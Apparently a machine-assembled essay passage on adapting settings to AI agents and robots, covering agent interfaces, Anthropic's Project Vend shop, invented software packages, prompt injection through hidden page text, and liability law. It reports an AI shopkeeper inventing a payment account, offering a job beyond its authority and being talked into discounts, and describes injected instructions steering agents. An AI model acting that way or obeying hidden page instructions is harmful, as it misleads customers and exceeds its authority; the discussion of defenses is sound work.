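Direct access also had gaps. An administrator can act as another user with two clicks in a browser, but the agents with direct access never managed to do this because the function depended on data stored by the browser. Bechard and colleagues, who work for ServiceNow, which makes one of the platforms, recommend that anything a user can do on screen should also be possible through the API.

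Other papers go further. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025) argues that APIs serve developers and web pages serve people, so agents need their own interfaces. *Building the Web for Agents* (2025) proposes a way for websites to declare the actions agents can take. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) regards interfaces like SWE-agent's as a transition to redesigning the software itself.

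On business platforms, agents did well with ordinary APIs that human programmers can also use, and worst with tool lists made specially for them. A complete, well-documented API therefore seems a safer investment than a separate web for agents. Site owners still have to pay for the API, however, and an agent that can't use pages made for people won't be able to use sites without one.

### An AI shopkeeper

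Tools and procedures can also change how an agent does a whole job. In 2025, Anthropic's *Project Vend* put a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and answered customers by chat, while people from Andon Labs filled the fridge. The shop lost money over about a month. A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes what changed next.

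| Failure in the first phase | Relevant change in the second phase |
|---|---|
| Quoted prices without research and sold metal cubes at a loss | The agent could always see what it had paid, and had to check prices and delivery times before quoting |
| Had trouble keeping track of customers and learning from mistakes | Software for customer records, and reminders |
| Told customers to pay into an account it had invented | A tool for creating payment links |
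| Gave discounts and free items to customers who pressed for them | Stricter instructions, and a second AI agent as manager |

Weekly losses became rare. Anthropic considers the required checks among the most effective changes and compares them to the procedures and checklists that keep human employees from making common mistakes.

The manager was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue involved. The manager ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots.

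The shopkeeper also remained easy to fool. It was ready to agree to a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such deals. It offered an employee a security job, though it had no authority to hire, at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. During a vote on the manager's name, one employee persuaded it, without evidence, that a large group had voted for one option, and it ended up announcing that a member of staff was the new chief executive.

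No one knows how much of the improvement came from the tools, because Anthropic also switched to newer models and its employees gradually lost interest in demanding discounts. To separate these effects, Anthropic would have to run the old and new models with each set of tools and similar customers. The project is better evidence about which mistakes remained. A price check can't help with an unusual law or a dishonest customer, and someone has to think of those problems to add checks for them.

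### Software packages that don't exist

Programmers install ready-made pieces of code, called *packages*, from public registries such as PyPI for Python. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Trying to install one would normally fail, but an attacker can register the invented name first and upload malicious code under it.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models invent package names. They tested 16 models on around 40,000 programming questions and collected over a million package recommendations, according to *PackMonitor* (2026). *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) reports that the rate of invented names depended on the model, its size and the programming language.

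In a later study, *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), 24.7% of the Python packages that eight models recommended did not exist. The eight included very small models, so the figure is weak evidence about the best current ones. Some modules come with Python and don't appear in the package registry. Counting them as nonexistent would have raised the rate to 32.3%.

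#### Changing the model

Supplying the models with retrieved information cut the rate to 11.5%. Several methods that adjusted the models' word selection raised it. *PackMonitor* aims to eliminate invented names by monitoring a model's output during generation. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) explores changing the model's parameters.

Checking that a package name exists doesn't help once an attacker has registered it. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) therefore also counts a package as invented if somebody first registered it after the model's training data ended. The model can't have learned about such a package, so a match with its name is suspicious. A safer coding tool would check a package's age and history and ask the programmer before installing anything new.

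#### Changing the registry

Registries could reserve the names that models invent most often, scan new packages for malicious code, or hold suspicious ones for review. Some of these steps would also help people, because attackers have long registered names that resemble popular packages to deceive programmers or catch their typing mistakes.

But reserving package names would protect only against invented names that somebody had already recorded, and a new model may invent different ones. Some languages also have no single registry that could reserve names. Go identifies packages by web address, and *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that its models invented more than half of the GitHub addresses they gave for Go packages.

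The burden would fall mostly on people who didn't cause the problem. PyPI belongs to a non-profit foundation, which would have to pay for reviewers and handle complaints. Honest developers would wait longer to publish, or find the name they wanted unavailable. The company whose model invents the names would pay nothing unless it contributed voluntarily. Registries should still take inexpensive precautions, because a malicious package can harm anyone who installs it. But AI companies are better placed to stop the bad recommendations and have less excuse for leaving the work to others.

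### When Soundslice made the error true

Something an AI model invents can also be harmless and even useful. Soundslice is a website that turns photographs of sheet music into notation that people can play and edit. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, Soundslice's founder, Holovaty (2025), describes noticing in the error logs that people were uploading screenshots of ChatGPT conversations. The screenshots contained *ASCII tablature*, a simple way to write guitar music with keyboard characters. Soundslice couldn't read this notation, but ChatGPT had been telling people that it could.

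Holovaty built the feature. The programmer Willison commented in *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* that this was easier than persuading OpenAI to correct ChatGPT. BusinessGhana's *ChatGPT hallucinated about music app Soundslice* reports that Holovaty was happy to help people but asked, "Should we really be developing features in response to misinformation?" Other programmers compared ChatGPT to a salesperson who promises customers a feature and leaves the developers to build it.

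The comparison to a salesperson is apt, but a company can discipline its own salespeople, and Soundslice had no such control over ChatGPT. By building the feature, Soundslice also removed a source of complaints that might have prompted OpenAI to act. Adapting to an error rewards it when whoever made it benefits from the repair or loses a reason to prevent the next one, so Soundslice did reward ChatGPT's error a little.

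Building the feature was probably still a good decision. The uploads showed that people wanted it, and they could use it whether or not they had heard of it from ChatGPT. A useful test is whether the company would have built the same thing if customers had asked for it. If ChatGPT had instead told people that Soundslice gave refunds after a year, honouring that promise would have cost the company money without improving its product. The better response would have been to correct the claim and press OpenAI to fix the error.

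Some developers invite such errors on purpose. In a Hacker News thread, also titled *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, a programmer describes asking a model to guess how an unfamiliar API works. If the guess is better than the real design, the programmer changes the API to match. A wrong guess can also reveal that the existing design is confusing. Rewarding the error in this way is harmless because the programmer can reject the suggestion and nobody else bears the consequences.

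### Text that only the agent reads

An agent and the person supervising it often see different versions of a web page, and the person may not realize this. The page-reading agent in Steiner and colleagues' experiment worked from an *accessibility tree*, a structured description of a page that browsers also provide to screen readers for blind people. The researchers had turned off its screenshots because adding them had made it perform worse in earlier tests.

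Such an agent can read text that a sighted person can't see, such as white letters on a white background. If the text contains an instruction, the agent may follow it. Security researchers call this attack *prompt injection*. For example, a shopping page could look normal to the customer but contain a hidden instruction to choose the most expensive offer. Even a customer who watches the whole visit might not notice anything wrong until the order arrives.

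Web pages designed for human eyes make agents harder to supervise, because a person can learn very little from a page's appearance about what an agent receives. America's road manual requires machine codes on signs to be invisible, which protects drivers, but on a web page the same invisibility keeps the supervisor from noticing a dangerous instruction.

Banning all invisible text would be too broad, because websites use hidden labels to describe buttons and pictures to blind visitors. An agent that works only from screenshots would see something closer to what its supervisor sees, but it would be prone to misclicks and might still read letters too faint for a person to notice. Structured access doesn't solve the problem either, because a product description sent through an API can also contain instructions for the agent, and the customer may never see that description.

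A better change to the environment would show the supervisor the text the agent received, with anything invisible on the page highlighted. Few people would read all of it, so the software should also stop and ask for approval before an agent spends money, sends private information or does something the user didn't request. Developers can train models to treat text on a page as information, not orders, which would protect users on every site. But a model that usually resists hidden instructions will sometimes fail, and an attacker can keep trying new wording, so agents still need limits on what they can do without approval.

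## Who should change, and who should pay

Website owners, browser makers and AI companies could all help protect agents from hidden instructions, but each has a reason to leave the work to the others. The party best able to make a repair doesn't have to pay for it. For example, a city can repaint a road and bill a robotaxi company. Engineers, economists and lawyers have developed standards for deciding who should make a change and who should pay for it, but each standard can give a bad answer on its own.

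### Remove the hazard first

Safety engineers rank precautions by how little they depend on people behaving well, a ranking that workplace-safety agencies teach as the *hierarchy of controls*. The best precaution removes the hazard or replaces it with something safer. Barriers and automatic cut-offs come next, because they work even when people are careless. Warnings, training and rules rank lower, since people forget or ignore them. Protective clothing and individual caution come last, because they fail whenever one exposed person makes a mistake.

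By this ranking, carmakers should repair a braking system that misses people wearing reflective strips before anyone asks pedestrians to dress differently. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), written by a group of experts that advised the European Commission, takes a similar approach to people inside the car. It calls for designs that are inherently safe even when users are tired, distracted or deliberately misusing the system. It cites a simulator study in which drivers had two seconds to take over after a sudden failure just before a curve. None kept the car on the road, so a warning at that point would have been useless.

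The ranking's main weakness is that it compares types of precaution and ignores how well each one works. A software repair that removes 10% of the errors ranks above a barrier that stops 99% of them. Removing a hazard can also bring back an older one, as when a city bans robotaxis and their passengers return to cars with human drivers. Engineers can use the ranking to decide where to look first, but they need numbers on each precaution's effects to choose between them.

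### Coverage, missing places and growth

Imagine a fleet of delivery robots that has 1 million encounters with people a year and makes 100 errors. The city could adapt its crossings, which would cut errors tenfold wherever the change was present, but the coverage would be only 80% of encounters. Alternatively, the operator could improve the model and halve the errors everywhere. If errors are spread evenly, the results are:

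| | Errors in the covered 80% | Errors in the other 20% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Setting change | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Model change | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Both | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Setting change, fleet tripled | 24 | 60 | 84 |

The setting change leaves fewer errors than the model change here, but only because its coverage is high. Below about 56% coverage, the model change would do better.

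Most of the 28 remaining errors happen at crossings that haven't been adapted. Eliminating all errors at the adapted crossings would reduce the total to 20, while extending coverage to 90% would reduce it to 19. The city should spend its next dollar on the unadapted crossings, unless they are much more expensive to adapt.

The crossings not yet adapted may also be the most dangerous, since a city might well start with wide, tidy ones that are easy to adapt. If the other 20% of encounters produced half of all the errors, the setting change would leave 55 errors, slightly more than the model change would.

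The figure of 14 for both changes assumes that the better model also halves the errors at adapted crossings. The total would be 18 if the model fixed only errors that the adapted crossings already prevented, and 10 if it fixed the ones they missed. An operator can find out which is closer only by testing the new model at both adapted and unadapted crossings.

Success can also encourage the operator to expand its fleet. If the fleet triples, the 28 errors become 84, almost as many as before the city did any work, although each encounter is as safe as it was before the expansion. The total stays at 84 only if 80% of the new encounters also happen at adapted crossings. If all 2 million extra encounters happened at unadapted crossings, the total would be 228.

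More errors by robots don't necessarily mean more harm overall. If the extra robots replaced delivery drivers who made 60 comparable errors per million encounters, they would prevent 120 errors and add 56. But if they carried parcels that nobody would otherwise have sent, they would add 56 errors and prevent none. A regulator therefore needs the error rate, the total number of errors, and an estimate of what the new trips replaced.

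### The cheapest precaution

These figures leave out cost, which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi put at the centre of accident law in his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* (Coleman, 2005) summarises the aim as minimising the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way to do this is to put the cost of an accident on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to act whenever prevention costs less than the expected harm.

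Suppose the delivery robots cause $15 million of harm a year. The operator could prevent it with better sensors for $10 million a year, or 100,000 residents could each buy a $20 radio tag every year, for $2 million in total. Calabresi's test seems to favour the tags, which would save society $8 million a year compared with the sensors. If courts made people without tags bear the cost of their own injuries, residents would have a reason to buy tags, but they would be paying to protect themselves from the operator's robots.

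The forum post *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* gives a similar example, in which a steam train sets fire to crops. If the cheapest way to prevent the fires is for the farmer to plant clover, which burns less easily, it might seem sensible to make the farmer liable. One commenter argues that the party able to prevent harm most cheaply will more often be the victim than the manufacturer, because victims are closer to the harm.

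Another comment points out that such comparisons often leave out the effort required of users, who have to be careful every time, whereas a manufacturer changes a design once. If charging and carrying a tag took each resident a minute a day, residents would together lose about 608,000 hours a year. At $15 an hour, that time is worth $9.1 million, which raises the cost of the tags to $11.1 million and makes the sensors the cheaper option.

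Careful accounting won't always protect bystanders, though, because a tag that needed no attention would still be cheaper than the sensors. Coleman raises the deeper objection that victims have to bear losses for a social goal, even though nobody thinks they are responsible for the accident. The same objection applies to bystanders who have to buy precautions.

Geistfeld (2014), in *Risk Distribution and the Law of Torts*, quotes Calabresi as treating fairness as a "veto or constraint" on reducing costs. Coleman complains that Calabresi did not make clear whether fairness was a constraint or just another goal, or what it required. The quotation resolves the first question but not the second.

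#### Paying the people who have to adapt

Compensation allows one person to act and another to pay. Geistfeld compares two rules for a community of 100 people. Under the first, everybody gains 1 unit of welfare. Under the second, 99 people gain 1.1 units each and one person loses 8. The second rule has the higher total, 100.9 against 100, so a planner who looks only at totals would choose it. The winners could then give the loser 9 units between them, leaving that person with the same gain as under the first rule and everyone else slightly better off.

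In the same way, the robot operator could buy the tags and pay residents for their trouble. Everybody could be better off if that cost less than the sensors. But if residents wanted more than $8 million in total, on top of the $2 million for the tags, the sensors would be the better choice.

Some people would refuse to carry a radio tag at any price, perhaps because they don't want a company to track them, and small children would lose theirs. Offering compensation is fair to these people only if they can decline it without losing protection, so the operator should remain liable for injuries to people without tags.

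The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Le Roy Fibre Company v. Chicago, Milwaukee & St. Paul Railway* (1914) supports this. The fibre company had stacked flax straw on its own land in Minnesota, 70 to 85 feet from a railway line, and a fire destroyed about 230 stacks. The jury found that the engine driver had carelessly let sparks escape, but the company lost because the jury also found it careless for stacking straw so close to the line. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning, holding that one owner's rights could not be "limited by the wrongs of another". The company had to take reasonable care against the dangers of a carefully run railway, but not against the railway's carelessness.

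By analogy, a pedestrian should look before crossing in front of a well-designed robotaxi but needn't choose clothing that a defective one can detect. It is hard to decide whether a robotaxi is defective when no company has built a better one. If it is as safe as current technology allows, the pedestrian bears the remaining risk under the railway rule.

#### Careful companies that grow

That remaining risk matters more as a fleet grows. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares two legal rules using the example of taxis. Under *negligence*, taxi drivers pay for accidents only if they were careless. Careful drivers therefore leave accident costs out of their fares, which leads to too many rides and too many accidents. Under *strict liability*, drivers pay even when they were careful, so fares include accident costs and demand falls.

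If each error cost $50,000, a strictly liable operator would pay $1.4 million for 28 errors and $4.2 million for 84. It would have a reason to triple its fleet only if the extra trips were worth at least the additional $2.8 million. Under a negligence rule, a careful operator would pay nothing in either case.

Shavell also proves that no liability rule of this kind gives both sides perfect incentives, because drivers will drive the right amount only if they bear all the losses, and the same is true of pedestrians and walking. The choice of rule depends on which activity is more important to limit. Few cities want people to walk less, so strict liability looks like the better choice for robots and robotaxis.

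*Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, by Logue, proposed such a system for physical injuries in March 2026. Manufacturers and deployers would pay regardless of fault, through a scheme modelled on workers' compensation. Logue looks for the cheapest *deterrable* cost avoider, because liability achieves little if the person who bears it won't respond. Consumers often misjudge risks, and their health insurers don't charge them more for using risky AI products. A toddler on a pavement is an even clearer example of someone liability can't deter.

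LawAI, a legal research organisation, points out that harmed bystanders also have no market leverage to demand a safer design, since they can't take their business elsewhere. According to an article in Lawfare, developers can both change the design and spread the cost through their prices.

The main objection to strict liability is the expense of insurance. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) argues that the usual case for strict liability leaves out how much it would raise the cost of compensating injured people. That increase could make a useful service more expensive or keep it off the market. A fixed schedule of payments, as in workers' compensation, might limit the cost, but it would also give some victims less than a court would.

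### Who bears the remaining risk

Even a fully compensated cyclist would rather not be injured, so Bonnefon and colleagues recommend that no category of road user, such as pedestrians or cyclists, face more risk from automated vehicles than from conventional driving. The limit would apply to every new model and update, so a company couldn't offset a dangerous release against the good record of its other cars. Less congestion or pollution couldn't make up for extra injuries either.

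They also want vehicles to adapt to vulnerable road users, instead of the other way round. A car might slow down near cyclists and give them more room, even if other drivers then have less. Unlike the British standard of a careful and competent driver, which concerns how well a vehicle drives, this principle also concerns who bears the remaining risk.

The group would measure each category's injuries against its time on the road. This is a useful safeguard. If robotaxis frightened most cyclists off a street, fewer cyclists would die there and the street would look safer, but the death rate per hour of cycling might not change.

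However, this principle can block changes that would save many lives. Imagine an update that cuts annual deaths among car occupants from 60 to 20 but raises those among cyclists from 10 to 11. The recommendation would forbid it, although 39 fewer people would die each year. A short delay to fix the problem for cyclists seems justified, since they gain nothing from the update and did not choose it, but a delay of several years would be very hard to defend.

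The experts accept some changes to the setting. They suggest revising a traffic rule if that would let automated vehicles drive safely without breaking it. On grounds of justice, they also object to burdens that people bear without adequate compensation, so a change that the company pays for could be acceptable.

### Knowing the machine before enclosing it

Nobody can design a fair setting change for a machine they don't understand. The philosopher Scott Robbins, in *AI and the path to envelopment*, lists five things to know before enclosing an AI system:

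- **Training data:** A skin-cancer detector that learned mostly from pictures of fair skin does poorly on darker skin.
- **Inputs:** These are the combined data from all the system's sensors and other sources. A mole classifier takes one picture, while a driverless car faces endless combinations.
- **Functions:** People can test how well a system works only if they know what it is for.
- **Outputs:** A car's function is to reach a destination, but its outputs include every turn, swerve and stop on the way.
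- **Boundaries:** A robot vacuum works on one floor of a home, which its owner can inspect for hazards. A robot that guided blind people outdoors could meet almost anything.

Safety depends on the combination of model and environment. A program that can only output legal Go moves is harmless whatever its inputs. A machine that can fire bullets might be acceptable in a bulletproof room.

Robbins applies this strictly to driverless cars. A complete envelope would exclude pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers, and road signs would have to send signals to the cars. He concludes that it would be unethical to deploy a machine if the envelope it needs is too difficult to build.

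That 2019 conclusion now looks too strong, because Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on unenclosed streets. Robbins considers the argument that holding back driverless cars leads to more deaths, but replies mainly that AI could still thrive in other uses, which does little for people whom driverless cars could have saved.

The five items are still a sensible minimum for a company that asks others to adapt, but a city could know all five and still not know how often the machine fails. Robbins accepts that an enclosed machine may be very bad at its job. To decide which crossings to adapt, the city also needs the machine's error profile, with figures for places with and without the change.

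Robbins also warns that the envelope itself may be unethical. If road budgets went to infrastructure for driverless cars, people who couldn't afford one might be left with crumbling roads. Working out the required envelope in advance gives the public a chance to refuse it.

### Who gets the blame

Changes to an environment often give someone a new task, such as darkening a room before a scan or watching a nearby robotaxi. If the machine then fails, that person may take the blame despite having had little control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

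One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water, and a related gauge misled them. The plant's managers had also ignored repeated trouble with clogged filters. Early newspaper headlines blamed human error.

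In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had failed to recognise her, and the car's original automatic braking was switched off while that software was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

People outside the system can become crumple zones too. Other drivers rear-ended Google's early self-driving cars surprisingly often, and the human drivers generally got the blame. Elish suggests that the cars may have contributed by driving in ways people didn't expect.

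Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and a person in a crumple zone may still have been careless. The Uber driver, for example, may have been watching a video, according to reports. Misplaced blame is also not inevitable. When a radiation-therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the public learned of it only after months of inquiries, and the blame fell on the manufacturer rather than the technicians, who had no way to see that the machine had malfunctioned.

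Whoever assigns a safety job should first check whether the person can do it. Atlanta's school district asked bus drivers to be careful around robotaxis, but the drivers had no way to control the cars.

### What product-liability law adds

The law already limits how far manufacturers can leave safety to others. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. A warning doesn't excuse a manufacturer that could reasonably have built the safer design. This rule is close to the engineers' ranking, but a manufacturer that violates it can be liable for damages.

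Directive (EU) 2024/2853 treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Bystanders can claim as well as customers. EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and its stricter rules cover products that reach the market after that date.

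Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product and how it will work with other products. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises after the sale if its own update caused the defect or if it failed to supply a necessary safety update. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

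Carmakers can clearly foresee that their cars will encounter people in reflective clothing, and another carmaker's success in the same test would be good evidence that a safer design exists. A manufacturer might reply that imperfect automatic braking is still better than none and that the human driver caused the crash. Courts should take that argument seriously, because liability for every pedestrian the system fails to detect could discourage carmakers from adding optional safety features.

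Lawyers disagree about how much of this law needs to change for AI. Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that targeted refinements are enough, and proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. In American law, a manufacturer is liable for such defects even if it took every possible care, so victims wouldn't have to identify a better design. But they would still have to show that the data were inadequate, which is hard from outside the company.

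An injury may also involve several parties. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists the model maker, the cloud provider, the company that customised the agent and the user who gave it a task. A victim shouldn't have to work out each party's share of liability before receiving any money. The victim should be able to recover the full amount from one liable company, which could then claim contributions from the rest.

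Product liability has a more basic gap for changes to the environment, because it compensates people for injuries but generally not for precautions. A pedestrian who buys a new jacket, or a patient who loses a day's wages because software rejected a photograph, usually has no injury to sue over. Even if a company is strictly liable for injuries, it can therefore save money by getting bystanders to take the precautions.

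### When changing the setting is the better choice

One advantage of changing the setting is speed. If the city in the delivery-robot example could adapt its crossings now but the better model would take three years, the adapted crossings would prevent 216 errors in the meantime. Waiting for the better model would leave people exposed to a danger that the city could already reduce.

Training can't fix some failures. No model can see a child completely hidden behind a parked lorry, but a city can ban parking near crossings, which would also help human drivers.

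Cities built kerb ramps so that wheelchair users could cross the street, but the ramps also helped many other people, such as parents with prams and workers with heavy trolleys. Clearer lane lines and better lighting installed for machines could similarly help people, which would justify some public money even if the machines later stopped needing them.

Smooth kerb ramps also removed the edge that blind people had used to tell where the pavement ended, so many cities added textured paving. A change that helps most people can still remove something a few rely on, and designers may not notice unless they ask those people.

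Kerb ramps for wheelchair users also differ morally from changes made for robots. Wheelchair users have as much right to the street as anyone else, and the street's design excluded them. A delivery robot has no such right, so its operator can ask for a ramp only because the robot's work benefits people, and the operator might be able to build a robot that climbs kerbs instead.

#### Upkeep and dependence

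An adapted setting keeps working only if somebody maintains it. If worn paint and broken equipment reduced coverage from 80% to 60%, the annual errors in the example would rise from 28 to 46. The operator might not notice at first, because its own software wouldn't have changed.

Machines can come to depend on the adaptation too. If developers trained and tested mainly at adapted crossings, the robots could get worse everywhere else. If the error rate at unadapted crossings doubled, the total would rise from 28 to 48.

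A good setting change also weakens the incentive to improve the model, even for a company that pays for every error. The better model would prevent 50 errors a year without the adapted crossings but only 14 with them, so developing it would save the operator less than a third as much. This weaker incentive is reasonable if the robots stay where they are, because less harm is left to prevent. It becomes a problem when the operator expands into places nobody has adapted.

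Charging the operator for upkeep would restore some of its incentive to improve the model. If the operator paid an annual fee for each adapted crossing, it would save the fees as well as the cost of the errors once its model no longer needed the crossings. The city could reduce the fee for changes that clearly helped people as well as robots. It could also approve each change for a fixed period and renew the approval only after the operator had reported its error rates at crossings with and without the change.
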